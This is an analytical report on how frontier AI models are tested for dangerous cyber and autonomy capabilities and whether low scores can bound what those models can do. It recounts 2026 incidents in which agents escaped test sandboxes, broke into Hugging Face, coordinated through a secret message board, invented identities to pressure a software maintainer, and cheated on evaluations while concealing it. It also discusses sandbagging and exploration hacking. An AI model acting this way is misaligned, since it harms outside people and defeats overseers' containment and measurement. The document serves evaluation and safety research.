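The range could also understate the danger. AISI expects scores to keep rising beyond 100 million tokens. A large company also has more machines and employees than a small simulated network, which may give an intruder more ways to proceed.

Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports results from FrontierCyber, a test that uses real software and hardware with no planted flaws. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began to release in September 2026, outperformed GPT-5.6 Sol on the easy, medium and hard challenges. Most of the medium and hard ones remained unsolved, and neither model solved any of the elite ones. But Astra found and exploited several zero-days that Sol had missed, including some in widely used software and mobile systems. A model can therefore fail most of a realistic test and still be dangerous, because one unknown flaw in popular software may expose very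 many people.

Other cyber tests have become too easy to measure the best models. *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the co-founder of a security company, who said his agents had beaten every public cyber benchmark within four weeks. The co-founder has a commercial interest in the claim, but it fits AISI's experience with its own tasks.

### The attacks of 2026

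OpenAI switches off some safeguards when it runs ExploitGym, an evaluation that measures whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. In July 2026, agents taking this test got out of their isolated environment, reached the internet and broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

OpenAI attributes most of the activity to an internal research model and a smaller part to GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had trained the internal model to be persistent and to work with other agents, and did not intend to release it. The agents were trying to do well on the test, and Fortune (2026) reports that they were looking for answers in Hugging Face's datasets.

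OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to examine what the agents did between July 7 and July 13. According to Fortune (2026), their 91-page analysis focuses on how the agents used a secret message board to work together.

On July 30, Anthropic disclosed that Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model had breached three real organisations during misconfigured cyber evaluations, Anadolu Agency reported. According to Obsolete's *The British Government's AI Security Institute Also Lost Control*, Irregular had accidentally given the models internet access, and OpenAI later disclosed that Irregular had made the same mistake with some of OpenAI's models, which hacked a real target.

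AISI's *Incident Report* covers an incident that happened between July 25 and July 28. It describes 122 runs in which seven models worked on two cyber ranges. In ten of them, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people and organisations. The most serious was an attempt to insert malicious code into a public software project. The agent invented several identities and used them to pressure the project's maintainer, who refused the code. AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

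Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions. It took such actions in 9 of its 43 runs (about 21%), compared with 1 of 35 runs for GPT-5.6 Sol. These rates are a poor guide to how often the models would take such actions elsewhere. Most of the actions came from one sustained effort by a single agent, and the runs were not independent, because later agents found and reused accounts and files that an earlier one had left behind.

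### What earlier tests had found

METR (2026) published its assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol on June 26, less than two weeks before the agents began the activity that led to the Hugging Face intrusion. METR concluded that the model's software and research abilities were not significantly beyond those of other leading models, and also reported that the model cheated and concealed misbehaviour. OpenAI had told METR about incidents in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to hide evidence, and METR saw the model reason about its test environment.

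METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had noticed and reported this behaviour, because OpenAI would then probably notice worse behaviour too. OpenAI's later account weakens that argument. On the day METR published, agents in an ExploitGym run took control of an internal OpenAI service. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day, and staff traced the activity to the evaluation. But the on-call team advised that there was no need to stop it, because people had not understood how serious the problem was.

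METR had also assessed a different model from the one that did most of the damage. A company's pre-release evaluations may not cover a prototype it never plans to release, even though the prototype is already running on the company's own systems.

AISI had also seen warning signs. A week before it discovered its own incident, it published *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, which reports that every model it examined had tried to cheat on its cyber tests. The Decoder puts the rate of attempts at between 7.8% of runs for Mythos Preview and 14.1% for GPT-5.4. In one case, AISI had accidentally made a task impossible, and the model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems. The attempt failed but set off a security alert.

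Evaluators therefore knew that these models would break the rules of a test, and that some would attack computers other than the intended target. AISI says it did not anticipate how far its agents would go in July, or that they would try to deceive real people.

### Ability, behaviour or containment?

Containment was weak in all these cases, though in different ways. OpenAI had meant to isolate its agents but failed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or did not act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. Agents had been leaving messages for one another since May, and some had reached the internet by the end of that month. In early July, OpenAI shut down the compromised service and fixed the flaws it knew about. It resumed testing two days later, and the agents then found another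 flaw.

AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access, so they did not need to escape. It had judged this risk acceptable for earlier models and says it did not revisit the decision quickly enough. Its staff noticed the attack through general security monitoring because nobody was watching the evaluation as it ran.

Better containment would have prevented the harm, but the lack of it does not explain why the agents attacked anyone. OpenAI concluded that its incident was as much a failure of alignment (getting a model to act as its developers intend) as of security, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*. A capability test cannot explain the attacks either, because nobody had asked the agents to attack those targets.

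AISI identified several circumstances that made this behaviour more likely. The task was hard, and in some runs a mistake in the prompt made it seem impossible to succeed within the rules. The instructions also didn't forbid deceiving people or misusing the internet. But some agents behaved this way even when they had what they needed to solve the task properly, so the faulty prompts are only part of the explanation.

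It is harder to judge whether the incidents revealed new abilities. ExploitGym already tests whether agents can find and exploit flaws, and models had completed AISI's range before July. In March, AISI had also introduced a benchmark to test whether agents could escape from isolated environments. It should not have been very surprising that some agents could break into another system.

Cooperation between the agents at OpenAI was less familiar. They shared stolen login details and working methods, so a new agent could start where another had stopped. Sharing progress can make a long task far easier to finish, as it does when a single agent keeps its progress after a failure. Evaluators usually score each run separately and estimate the effect of many attempts by assuming the attempts are independent. Their scores may therefore badly understate what a group of communicating agents can do.

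The Hugging Face attack also weakens the main reason for discounting results from undefended ranges, because the agents succeeded against a working company's systems, of a kind OpenAI describes as hardened. But one successful attack does not give a success rate, and the agents also made many failed attempts. AISI's agents failed to deceive the maintainer, although AISI says that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow.

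### Safer tests and realistic tests

AISI had given its agents internet access so that they could download tools and work under conditions like those of a capable human attacker. It is now building finer network controls into its ranges, as well as monitoring that can block an action during a test. Staff must also justify giving agents internet access instead of allowing it by default. In an October update, AISI described further security changes and remaining work.

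These changes could lower scores for reasons unrelated to a model's ability, and an evaluator who ignored this would understate the danger. A real attacker can look up a newly published flaw or download an obscure program, and an agent that cannot do so may fail a task it would otherwise complete.

Restricting access can also make a score more accurate, because searching the internet for solutions was one of the common forms of cheating that AISI found. To separate these effects, evaluators could run some tasks with and without internet access, under close supervision, and read the records of the successful runs.

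Another option is to give agents approved copies of the software they need. OpenAI had tried this, letting its agents obtain software packages only through an internal service meant to limit their contact with the internet. The agents exploited flaws in that service to get out. A more realistic test environment needs more connections, and a capable agent can attack each of them.

AISI has also used simulations, in which an agent can appear to attack outsiders without reaching anyone. In September, it reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks (tampering with software other people rely on) more often than earlier OpenAI models. The Next Web reported that this happened in 29.2% of simulated runs with Astra and 6.3% with GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI tested a pre-release version of Astra with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off.

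OpenAI, by contrast, says that in its own alignment tests, Astra was less likely than Sol overall to break security and safety restrictions. Both findings could be correct, because a model can behave better on average but worse in one kind of situation. OpenAI acknowledges in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that observing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable in every setting.

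It is also unclear how well behaviour in a simulation predicts behaviour in the real world. A model might attack more freely if it suspects that the people are imaginary. AISI does not know when its agents in July understood that they were affecting real people, or how strongly they believed they were in a fictional scenario. If they thought it was fiction, real people may have little protection from a model that believes it is in a test.

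### How METR calculates a time horizon

For autonomy, the best-known measure is METR's time horizon. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* says that METR ran each model about eight times on each task and then fitted a logistic curve, which relates the chance of success to the logarithm of the time a skilled person needs. One way to write this curve is:

p / (1 − p) = (h / t)^b

Here p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, and h is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which p is 50%. The exponent b describes how quickly the odds of success fall as tasks get longer. If b is 1, doubling the length of a task halves the odds of success, and the model has an 80% chance on tasks a quarter as long as its 50% horizon. A model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours would then have an 80% horizon of 4 hours.

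METR therefore estimates the horizon from a fitted curve, and it needs both successes and failures on tasks near the horizon to locate it well. The method has been fairly stable within the range that its tasks cover. When METR (2026) revised its tasks in January and recalculated the horizons of 14 models, most new estimates fell within the uncertainty ranges of the old ones.

### When the tasks are too short

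The method becomes unreliable when a model succeeds at nearly every task. In May 2026, METR put the 50% horizon of an early version of Mythos Preview at "at least 16 hours". Only 5 of the 228 tasks in METR's collection were that long. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* treats estimates above 16 hours as unreliable with these tasks.

To see why, suppose a model attempts five 16-hour tasks once each and completes all of them. If b is 1 and the attempts are independent, a model with a 16-hour horizon would complete all five about 3% of the time, one with a 160-hour horizon about 62%, and one with a 2,000-hour horizon about 96%. The perfect score is good evidence that the horizon is longer than 16 hours, but only weak evidence about whether it is a month of human work or a year.

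A test cannot give an upper bound on a model's ability when the model already succeeds at nearly all of its tasks. Extra runs on the same tasks would not fix this, because the model would keep succeeding. METR would need longer tasks, which are expensive to make and time because a skilled person has to spend days or weeks on each one.

Small choices in the analysis also have larger effects near the ceiling. METR (2026) reported in March that correcting a mistake in its curve fitting lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. The correction changed the figures for older models much less, because METR had enough tasks of the right length to measure them.

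### Three results for GPT-5.6 Sol

Cheating can make a far larger difference. METR detected a higher rate of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had run in the same scaffold. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer. METR calculated the model's time horizon in three ways.

| Treatment of detected cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
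|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

The highest estimate is more than 20 times the lowest, even though all three come from the same runs. METR does not consider any of them a robust measurement.

Counting cheating as failure can understate ability, because a model that took a shortcut might have been able to do the task properly. Counting it as success credits the model with work it did not do. Leaving those attempts out avoids both errors but removes much of the evidence. For Sol, excluding them left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that mattered most, which is why the interval extends to 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work.

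Choosing the highest figure, 270 hours, would not give a safety engineer a conservative estimate. METR's tasks cannot support an estimate that long however the model completes them, so the figure is no more an upper bound than the others. METR instead relied on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores, supplied by OpenAI, to conclude that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research. That conclusion may well be right, but the time horizon contributed little to it.

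Better detection would help, but AISI's experience suggests it will be difficult. When AISI asked models about their behaviour, the models did not reliably admit to cheating and described it as wrong less than half the time. They often did not mention the cheating in their written reasoning either. AISI uses an automated monitor to find suspicious runs and checks the transcripts by hand before publishing a capability score. It believes no successful cheating remains in its published results but cannot guarantee this.

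An evaluator who records cheating on a cyber test only as a failure discards evidence of hacking skill. For example, the agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to cheat on their test.

### Why autonomy scores can overstate practical work

Evaluators prefer tasks that a computer can score, because they can then run hundreds of attempts cheaply. These tasks have a clear goal and a definite end, but much professional work has neither, and people often disagree about whether someone has done it well.

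Many solutions that pass the tests in SWE-bench, a widely used set of software problems, would not be good enough for a project to adopt, according to a study listed in METR's progress report for February (METR, 2026). Working code can still be hard to maintain or fail to fit the rest of the program. An agent with a time horizon of several hours therefore may not be able to do every job of that length at a company.

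Open-ended research is even further from what these tests measure. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. They gave agents six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing to answer each question, then asked the papers' authors to grade the results. Because the papers were unpublished, the agents could not look up the answers.

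The agents did all the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on the research questions, and the original authors rejected both results. The main runs used Claude Opus 4.8, and a further run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers had a similar outcome.

The original authors had spent a long time on the same questions, so they were well placed to judge the work, but they may also have preferred answers that resembled their own. The larger weakness is that the study had only two questions. If these were a random sample, two failures in two attempts would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a success rate of up to 78%. Kirgis and colleagues call their results early evidence, and the detailed account of where the agents struggled is more informative than the number of failures.

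The study gives good reason to doubt that a long time horizon on software tasks means an agent can run a research programme. A research agent has to decide which questions are worth pursuing and whether an answer is convincing, and no automatic test can determine either. The study is much less reassuring about hacking, where success is usually obvious at once.

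## Under what conditions does a low score support an upper bound?

A developer who wants to release a model because of a low score needs some reason to think that nobody else will get much more out of it than the evaluators did. Evaluators cannot give the model to real terrorists to find out, so Josh Clymer, in an essay for Redwood Research, suggests replacing each party they fear with a stand-in that is at least as dangerous, which he calls a bounding adversary. If the stand-in cannot do the harm, the party it replaces probably cannot either.

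### Stand-ins for people and for the model

To put an upper bound on what people could do with a model, evaluators have a red team prompt it, build scaffolds for it and fine-tune it for the dangerous task. Clymer calls this human-bounding elicitation. It works if the red team has more labour and skill than the attackers, as in Redwood's comparison of a hundred contractors with lone terrorists. The red team can use any better scaffold that someone publishes, just as a lone terrorist could, so it doesn't have to outdo every AI researcher in the world.

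The size of a red team is much less informative about what the model might do when nobody asks it to. After release, something in the model's everyday work could prompt it to use an ability that it never used in the tests. To put an upper bound on this behavior, evaluators need to test a version of the model that they have prompted or trained to behave as badly as the released model plausibly might. Clymer calls this generalization-bounding elicitation. In Redwood's backdoor example, researchers have the model attack a company's code as well as it can. If it rarely gets a backdoor past the monitoring, the released model should not do so more often, whatever its goals.

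This is harder to check, because the evaluators have to show that their version of the model performs as well as it can. Some misuse tests need both kinds of stand-in. If a model withheld a biology skill from the red team but used it to help a customer, the customer would do better than the red team, even with less skill and money.

### Inability arguments in safety cases

Safety engineers set out this kind of reasoning in a safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular setting. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), the UK formally introduced safety cases for its nuclear industry in 1965. *Safety Cases* (2024), by Clymer and colleagues, describes several types for AI. In an inability argument, the developer claims that a system is too weak to cause an unacceptable outcome, even if someone published it and removed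 every restriction. The argument makes six claims:

- A red team has identified strategies that users or the model could follow to cause the harm.
- The red team has designed proxy tasks such that a model that fails them could not carry out those strategies.
- The model fails the proxy tasks even after fine-tuning.
- Fine-tuning reliably brings out the model's ability on those tasks.
- The model will keep failing them throughout its deployment, even if it learns or people modify it.
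- The red team is good enough at thinking of strategies to compete with users and with the model.

Even with good evidence for each claim, there can be a lot of doubt about whether all six are true. If a developer were 95% sure of each claim, and the claims were independent, the probability that all six were true would be only about 74% (0.95^6). If even one were false, the argument would no longer show that the model was safe, though the model might still be safe.

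Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, set out an inability argument for hacking. They begin with a risk model that specifies an attacker, a type of attack and a target. In their example, a technical person without security expertise uses the AI model to find and exploit flaws in critical national infrastructure. The proxy tasks are two sets of capture-the-flag puzzles, one on finding flaws and one on exploiting them. To set the threshold, evaluators would measure how well non-experts and cybersecurity apprentices do on the puzzles with only internet search. The developer then has to show that the model cannot raise a non-expert's performance to an apprentice's level, whether it gives advice or works as an agent.

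Goemans and colleagues suggest testing at least the easiest harmful scenarios, because a model that cannot help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones. This saves a lot of work, but a model may fail at a task that people find easy and still succeed at one they find hard.

No proxy task can cover a type of attack that nobody has thought of. For such attacks, the template relies on monitoring after release and a plan for taking the model offline. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that harm could occur before the developer can respond, and that companies have strong incentives not to withdraw their products.

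### How a model could defeat each kind of test

Redwood Research's essay is partly a response to Evan Hubinger's *When can we trust model evaluations?*, which classifies tests by what a model would have to do to defeat them.

| Kind of test | What evaluators must assume |
|---|---|
| Prompting, with no fine-tuning for the task | The model is not gaming the test |
| Reinforcement learning on the task | The model is not exploration hacking |
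| Supervised fine-tuning on examples from the same source as the test questions | The model is not gradient hacking |
| Examining how the model works internally | Not yet clear |

Hubinger trusts evaluations that rely on prompting least, because nothing penalises the model for a wrong answer. A cautious model could treat every situation as a test until it saw something evaluators could not fake, such as the factors of a number too large for anyone to factorise, which it could check by multiplying them.

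Reinforcement learning penalises failure, but exploration hacking can defeat it. To make that harder, Hubinger suggests training the model on whatever weak demonstrations people can write, then using reinforcement learning to improve on them. A model that was holding back would then have to guess which tasks people could demonstrate. Clymer adds that people could tell the model which strategy to try and check that it did.

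Hubinger expected supervised fine-tuning to remain reliable until models were well beyond human ability, because to resist it, a model would have to predict how training would change its own thinking. He made an exception for models that can edit their own parameters or store commitments to themselves in a database.

Clymer is less confident, mainly because of ordinary problems such as human demonstrations that suit the model badly. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) also points out that drawing training and test examples from the same source is easy for multiple-choice questions but harder for long agent tasks. Each step of a long task depends on what the model did before, so the model soon reaches situations that were not in the demonstrations. Nobody knows whether an advanced model could exploit the difference between these situations and the demonstrations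 to go back to underperforming.

Hubinger considers both kinds of fine-tuning useful mainly for measuring capability, not propensity.

### Eight conditions for an upper bound

These arguments imply eight conditions for treating a low score as an upper bound.

The testers must be at least as skilled and well funded as the attacker, or the attacker might succeed where they failed. To check this, the developer has to say who the attacker is and compare the two sides' staff, money, time and data. Barnett and Thiergart think testers can probably outperform amateurs but might not match a government, whose abilities are secret. Spending more may not solve this because, as Goemans and colleagues point out, a government may have a private collection of software flaws on which to fine-tune a model.

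Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) aims for about as much elicitation as a motivated attacker would carry out, and describes requiring more as probably too conservative and a poor use of effort. This may be a sensible use of a safety team's time, but a team that only matches the attacker will sometimes miss what the attacker finds, so the developer would need a larger safety margin.

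Evaluators must also remove refusals, because an attacker may bypass them. They can count the refusals on the test tasks themselves and read a sample of the other failures for vague or unfinished answers. The count alone is not enough because a model trained not to refuse can still underperform without openly refusing.

Fine-tuning on similar tasks is necessary because it can bring out abilities that prompts miss, as it did with password-locked models. Clymer's argument for it requires that a model that would underperform on the test tasks also underperforms on the training tasks, and that training removes the underperformance. Evaluators can check whether improvement carries over to held-out tasks. Goemans and colleagues recommend repeated rounds of prompting, scaffolding and fine-tuning until the model no longer fails for trivial reasons and more work adds little. *Safety Cases* prefers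 supervised fine-tuning to reinforcement learning because a failure to improve under reinforcement learning is weaker evidence that the ability is missing.

A low score supports an upper bound only if the token budget is large enough that the last few doublings added almost nothing to the score. In AISI's capture-the-flag tests, scores were still rising at 50 million tokens. A plateau applies only to the setup tested, so evaluators should check for it again after they fine-tune the model or change its scaffold. They also need to allow for the number of attempts an attacker could make.

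Before relying on an elicitation method, evaluators should show that it works on models with known hidden skills. Otherwise, when a model fails a test, they cannot tell whether it lacks the skill or the method failed to elicit it. Clymer suggests extending the work on password-locked models by checking whether a method predicts how well such a model does in a mock deployment, then repeating the test with models that underperform in other ways.

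Artificially hidden skills may not behave like natural ones, and Clymer notes two further limits to such stress tests. A sufficiently capable model might resist elicitation in a real evaluation but not in the stress test, and researchers can only hide a skill that they have already seen the model use. The second limit matters most for an upper bound, because the bound has to cover abilities that nobody has yet elicited.

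A low score supports an upper bound only if the proxy task is easier than the harm and necessary for it. If nobody can cause the harm without doing the proxy task, the chance of the harm cannot be higher than the chance of completing the task. Failing a hard or optional task proves much less. For example, *Safety Cases* suggests having a model set up an account on a site that pays for small online jobs, as a test of whether it could survive and copy itself on the internet. A model that failed might still earn money another way. In misuse cases, the attacker may be able to do the step that the model cannot. Developers can ask outside experts to look for a route to the harm that avoids the proxy task. Goemans and colleagues also recommend outside validation because commercial pressure might lead evaluators to choose tasks that the model does badly on.

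The developer needs a safety margin because people will find better ways to use the model after the test. METR (2024) notes that these improvements could come from the developer before its next evaluation or from outsiders, particularly if someone steals the model. The developer can estimate the margin by using current methods to retest a model that was tested a year ago and seeing how much the score has risen. *Safety Cases* recommends measuring ability on a continuous scale, for instance with easier versions of the dangerous task, because a pass or fail result does not show how close the model is to the threshold.

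Finally, the developer must set a date for repeating the test, because a margin covers only a limited amount of progress. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* describes a safety case as a document that engineers maintain until they retire the system. In its evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR extrapolated the trend aggressively over the next six months and concluded that further development in that period would pose low risk for the threats it studied, but it could not rule out a sudden break in the trend. A developer should therefore also state what would bring the date forward, such as a much better public scaffold or a new fine-tuning service for customers.

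### A low score that does not leave enough room

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer will add safeguards if a model could reach 60% on a set of cyber tasks. The model scores 30% with 2 million tokens per attempt, so its capability seems well below the threshold.

The score rises by 4 percentage points with each doubling of the budget, and the developer thinks that an attacker could afford 64 million tokens. That is five doublings, which add 20 points. Experience with similar models suggests another 10 points for fine-tuning and 5 for better methods before the next test:

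30 + (5 × 4) + 10 + 5 = 65

The 65% estimate is above the threshold, so the developer cannot use the original 30% to argue that the model needs no more safeguards. With the same allowances, that argument would have required a score below 25% at 2 million tokens.

Fine-tuning and extra tokens might fix the same failures, so their gains may not simply add up. If a larger budget already lets the model solve every task that fine-tuning would add, fine-tuning adds nothing at 64 million tokens, and the estimate falls to 55%. The two could also strengthen each other. A fine-tuned model might make fewer mistakes on long attempts and gain 6 points per doubling of the budget instead of 4. It would then start at 40%, reach 70% at 64 million tokens and end at 75% after the allowance for progress. The threshold lies between these two estimates.

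The starting score is uncertain too. If it came from 15 successes in 50 independent attempts, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 18% to 45%. The rise per doubling might also shrink before the budget reached 64 million tokens.

The developer could remove much of this uncertainty by fine-tuning the model and testing it with the full 64 million tokens. The developer would still have to forecast the 5 points for future progress, but would no longer have to guess how the other gains combine.

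### Closed and open weights

The 5 points in the example cover only the time until the next test. If the developer keeps the model on its own servers, it can then rerun the tests with the latest scaffolds and fine-tuning methods. If the new estimate exceeds the threshold, the developer can add filters, restrict access or withdraw the model. Clymer treats a changing deployment as a series of short periods during which the model and its surroundings stay roughly fixed. The developer needs a new bound for each period, and each bound has to hold only until that period ends.

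A developer that publishes the weights cannot renew the bound this way, because it does not control the copies. The original bound must cover every scaffold, tool and fine-tuning method that anyone might apply to the model for as long as copies exist. Clymer doubts that a developer could find a stand-in for the whole machine-learning research community. Goemans and colleagues say that a safety case for an open model may need more foresight because nobody can effectively take the model offline.

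Suppose a closed model and an open model each have a full estimate of 45%, before any allowance for future progress, and better methods add 5 points every six months. Both models reach the 60% threshold after 18 months. The closed model's developer can anticipate this and add safeguards in time, while the open model's developer can warn people but cannot change what they do with their copies.

Someone who steals a closed model's weights can use it like an open model, possibly without the developer's knowledge. Barnett and Thiergart note that evaluators may have advantages over attackers, such as a version of the model without safety training and the ability to fine-tune it. A thief who can fine-tune the stolen model gains much the same advantages, so a safety case that relies on the evaluators' advantages also needs evidence that the weights are secure. A model offered with a fine-tuning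 service falls between closed and open, because customers can change its behaviour but the developer can monitor them and end the service.

An upper bound for an open model is still possible if the model is weak enough. *Safety Cases* gives the example of GPT-2, which is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Even then, the developer can't easily rule out every later improvement, so it needs a large margin.

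### Can a finite search show that a model is unable?

Barnett and Thiergart object to upper bounds on the grounds that more training or a new scaffold might always turn a failure into a success. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* similarly says that some further improvement is always possible, so there is no clear point at which to stop.

As a matter of logic, the objection is correct, because evaluators cannot try methods that nobody has invented.

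But a release decision requires only good reason to think that particular attackers, with particular resources, will not get the model to do something before a particular date, not proof that it never could. Attackers, like evaluators, can make only a finite search. If the evaluators have searched more thoroughly, with more skill and better access to the model, an attacker would need luck or special knowledge to succeed where they failed. Barnett and Thiergart accept this in principle for misuse, although they thought it extremely likely that the evaluations of 2024 missed important threats or abilities.

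The reply is most convincing for amateur attackers using a closed model over a few months. Even then, evaluators must compare their own search with the combined efforts of everyone else who might be searching. If each of 1,000 people independently had a 0.1% chance of finding a method that the red team missed, there would be a 63% chance that at least one found it. Most of those people might be harmless hobbyists, but a terrorist could use whatever they published. The developer therefore has to watch for new methods and repeat its tests when they appear.

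A developer may be unable to show that its testers can get as much out of a model as a government with secret expertise could. Barnett and Thiergart suggest that such governments may have little reason to put much effort into a model that is no better than their own staff. They would have more reason if the model did something new or let them automate attacks on a large scale.

The reply is weakest when the concern is what the model might do by itself, because the model may use abilities that no human tester has found. Barnett and Thiergart give the example of a system that discovers a new type of software flaw. Evaluators could not fine-tune it on examples of that flaw because they would not have any. Clymer similarly accepts that there is no reason to expect training to bring out good performance that people can neither demonstrate nor recognise.

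More capable models make the argument harder in another way, because they may pass the tests. *Safety Cases* rates inability arguments as practical and potentially strong but expects them to stop working as systems improve. A system that could automate half of all cognitive work would probably also have some of the dangerous abilities. Anthropic already treats Mythos 5 as able to help people with basic training make known biological weapons, so it cannot use an inability argument for that threat. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) expects developers of sufficiently advanced systems to argue instead that a system could do the harm but reliably would not, and a capability score cannot show that it reliably would not.

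## Do developers and regulators meet these conditions?

Developers and regulators accept most of these conditions in principle, but they rarely specify how much elicitation is enough or how large a safety margin should be. Anthropic once specified both. Its original Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, called for spending 1% of compute on elicitation and keeping a sixfold buffer to allow for further scaling. Such a buffer has to be larger than the growth between tests. A company that retests each time its models' effective compute grows fourfold would have some room to spare with a sixfold buffer, but not with a threefold one.

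Anthropic dropped both numbers in October 2024. According to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), specific methods can go out of date, and the science of evaluations was too immature to determine exactly how large the buffer should be. Under the replacement rules, evaluators were to match the effort they expected from attackers and estimate informally how further research would affect the results.

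At the same time, Anthropic admitted that it had not fully followed the old rules. Some of its evaluations lacked basic techniques, such as best-of-N sampling (generating several answers and keeping the best) and prompting the model to reason step by step. In one domain, it did not design the tests to establish the sixfold buffer. Anthropic thought the risk of substantial under-elicitation was low. Still, a shortfall is easier to spot against a fixed number than against a requirement to match a hypothetical attacker, because people can keep disputing whether evaluators met that requirement.

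### What the companies' current policies require

The main text of Anthropic's current policy, version 3.4 of July 2026, has no rule on elicitation or fine-tuning. Anthropic writes that it cannot yet give "highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. It commits instead to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months that covers all its publicly deployed models and the evidence about their capabilities. It must also publish a separate analysis when it deploys a significantly more capable model.

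This schedule largely meets the condition on retesting, because each new report also covers older models. However, the policy does not require evaluators to rerun old tests with newer scaffolds, which is how they would find out whether a released model had become more dangerous.

OpenAI has two overlapping policies. Its *Preparedness Framework*, last updated in April 2025, defines the High and Critical thresholds. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company meets its legal obligations in California and the European Union. In the latter, OpenAI says it treats one-time elicitation as a lower bound on what a model may do in real use, and applies "appropriate safety margins". OpenAI also decides in advance which test scores would indicate a possible threshold crossing, and records foreseeable conditions under which its case for release might no longer hold.

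OpenAI also writes in this framework that some evaluations can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold. A lower bound can do this only if the margin covers the difference between the measured score and the most that users could get out of the model. OpenAI doesn't give the size of the margin or a method for calculating it, and it makes the final decision through a "holistic judgment" of all the evidence. METR had the same difficulty when it reviewed gpt-oss, because OpenAI would not share its internal thresholds.

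In August 2026, after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI said it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. The company still used the High and Critical levels when it later released GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says that since the incident the company has introduced safety cases and now requires a model to pass a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and again before public release. These changes mainly strengthen containment, monitoring and alignment checks, which could make a dangerous model less likely to cause harm but do not make a low capability score more reliable.

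Google DeepMind's current *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, April 2026) identifies capability levels at which a model could pose severe risks without further safeguards. The company says it uses protocols throughout a model's life to detect when the model reaches these levels, and involves outside parties "where required or appropriate". In *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, frontierrisk welcomes the new version's stronger security requirements but finds that the framework still relies on internal judgment, with limited outside accountability. In its 2025 paper on technical safety, the company aimed to match the effort of a motivated attacker when eliciting a model's capabilities.

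### The EU Code and METR's advice

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models is more specific about elicitation than Anthropic's policy. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) summarises the relevant appendix (3.2). Companies that sign the Code must use elicitation methods that are at least state-of-the-art and that minimise both under-elicitation and deception by the model. Their elicitation effort must match the capabilities of potential attackers and the expected use of the model. The listed examples include fine-tuning, prompting, scaffolds, tools, rate limits and how much computing the model may use during the test.

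This covers several of the conditions for an upper bound, including the comparison between evaluators and attackers. But "state of the art" is open to interpretation. If every developer tests with small token budgets and no fine-tuning, a company could argue that this is the state of the art. A developer that only matches the attacker also needs a safety margin.

Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) reports that the Code requires signatories to set "clear and measurable thresholds" for acceptable risk and explain how these guide their decisions. Read strictly, this requires a company to publish, or at least record, the result that would stop a release.

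METR (2025) has published a sample safety framework, partly derived from the EU Code, for developers to adapt. It includes state-of-the-art elicitation and appropriate safety margins, and it sets points during development and deployment that trigger lighter or fuller evaluations. It also includes open-ended testing to discover unexpected abilities, which partly addresses Barnett and Thiergart's worry about threats that nobody has listed.

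| Condition | Anthropic | OpenAI | EU Code and METR's sample framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elicitation | No rule in the main text | Treats a one-time result as a lower bound | State-of-the-art methods that match likely attackers |
| Safety margin | No fixed size | "Appropriate", with no fixed size | "Appropriate" |
| Retesting | A Risk Report every three to six months, and an extra analysis after a large jump in capability | Assessment may continue after release | Set trigger points during development and deployment |
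| Thresholds | Describes capabilities in words and does not fix the tests in advance | Sets test scores in advance, then makes a holistic judgment | Clear and measurable |

Regulators have based many of their requirements on what companies were already doing. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that company frameworks served as a foundation for California's SB-53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. In introducing its own framework, Anthropic explains that California's law requires frontier developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. Publication lets outsiders see whether a company has a margin or a retesting schedule, but does not ensure that either is adequate.

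### Treating a threshold as crossed

A developer can sometimes avoid having to prove that a model lacks an ability. If it cannot rule out that the model has reached a threshold, it can add the safeguards anyway, which is called precautionary classification. OpenAI did this at the High level for biology in July 2025 and for cybersecurity in February 2026.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the threshold on a test is 60% and a model scores 45%. The developer thinks a determined user could add 5 to 25 percentage points, which would put the model's true ability between 50% and 70%. If the developer waits for proof of danger before adding safeguards, it would release this model without them, because 45% is below 60%. If it must rule out the danger, it would add them, because the true ability could be as high as 70%, and it would omit them only if the model scored below 35%.

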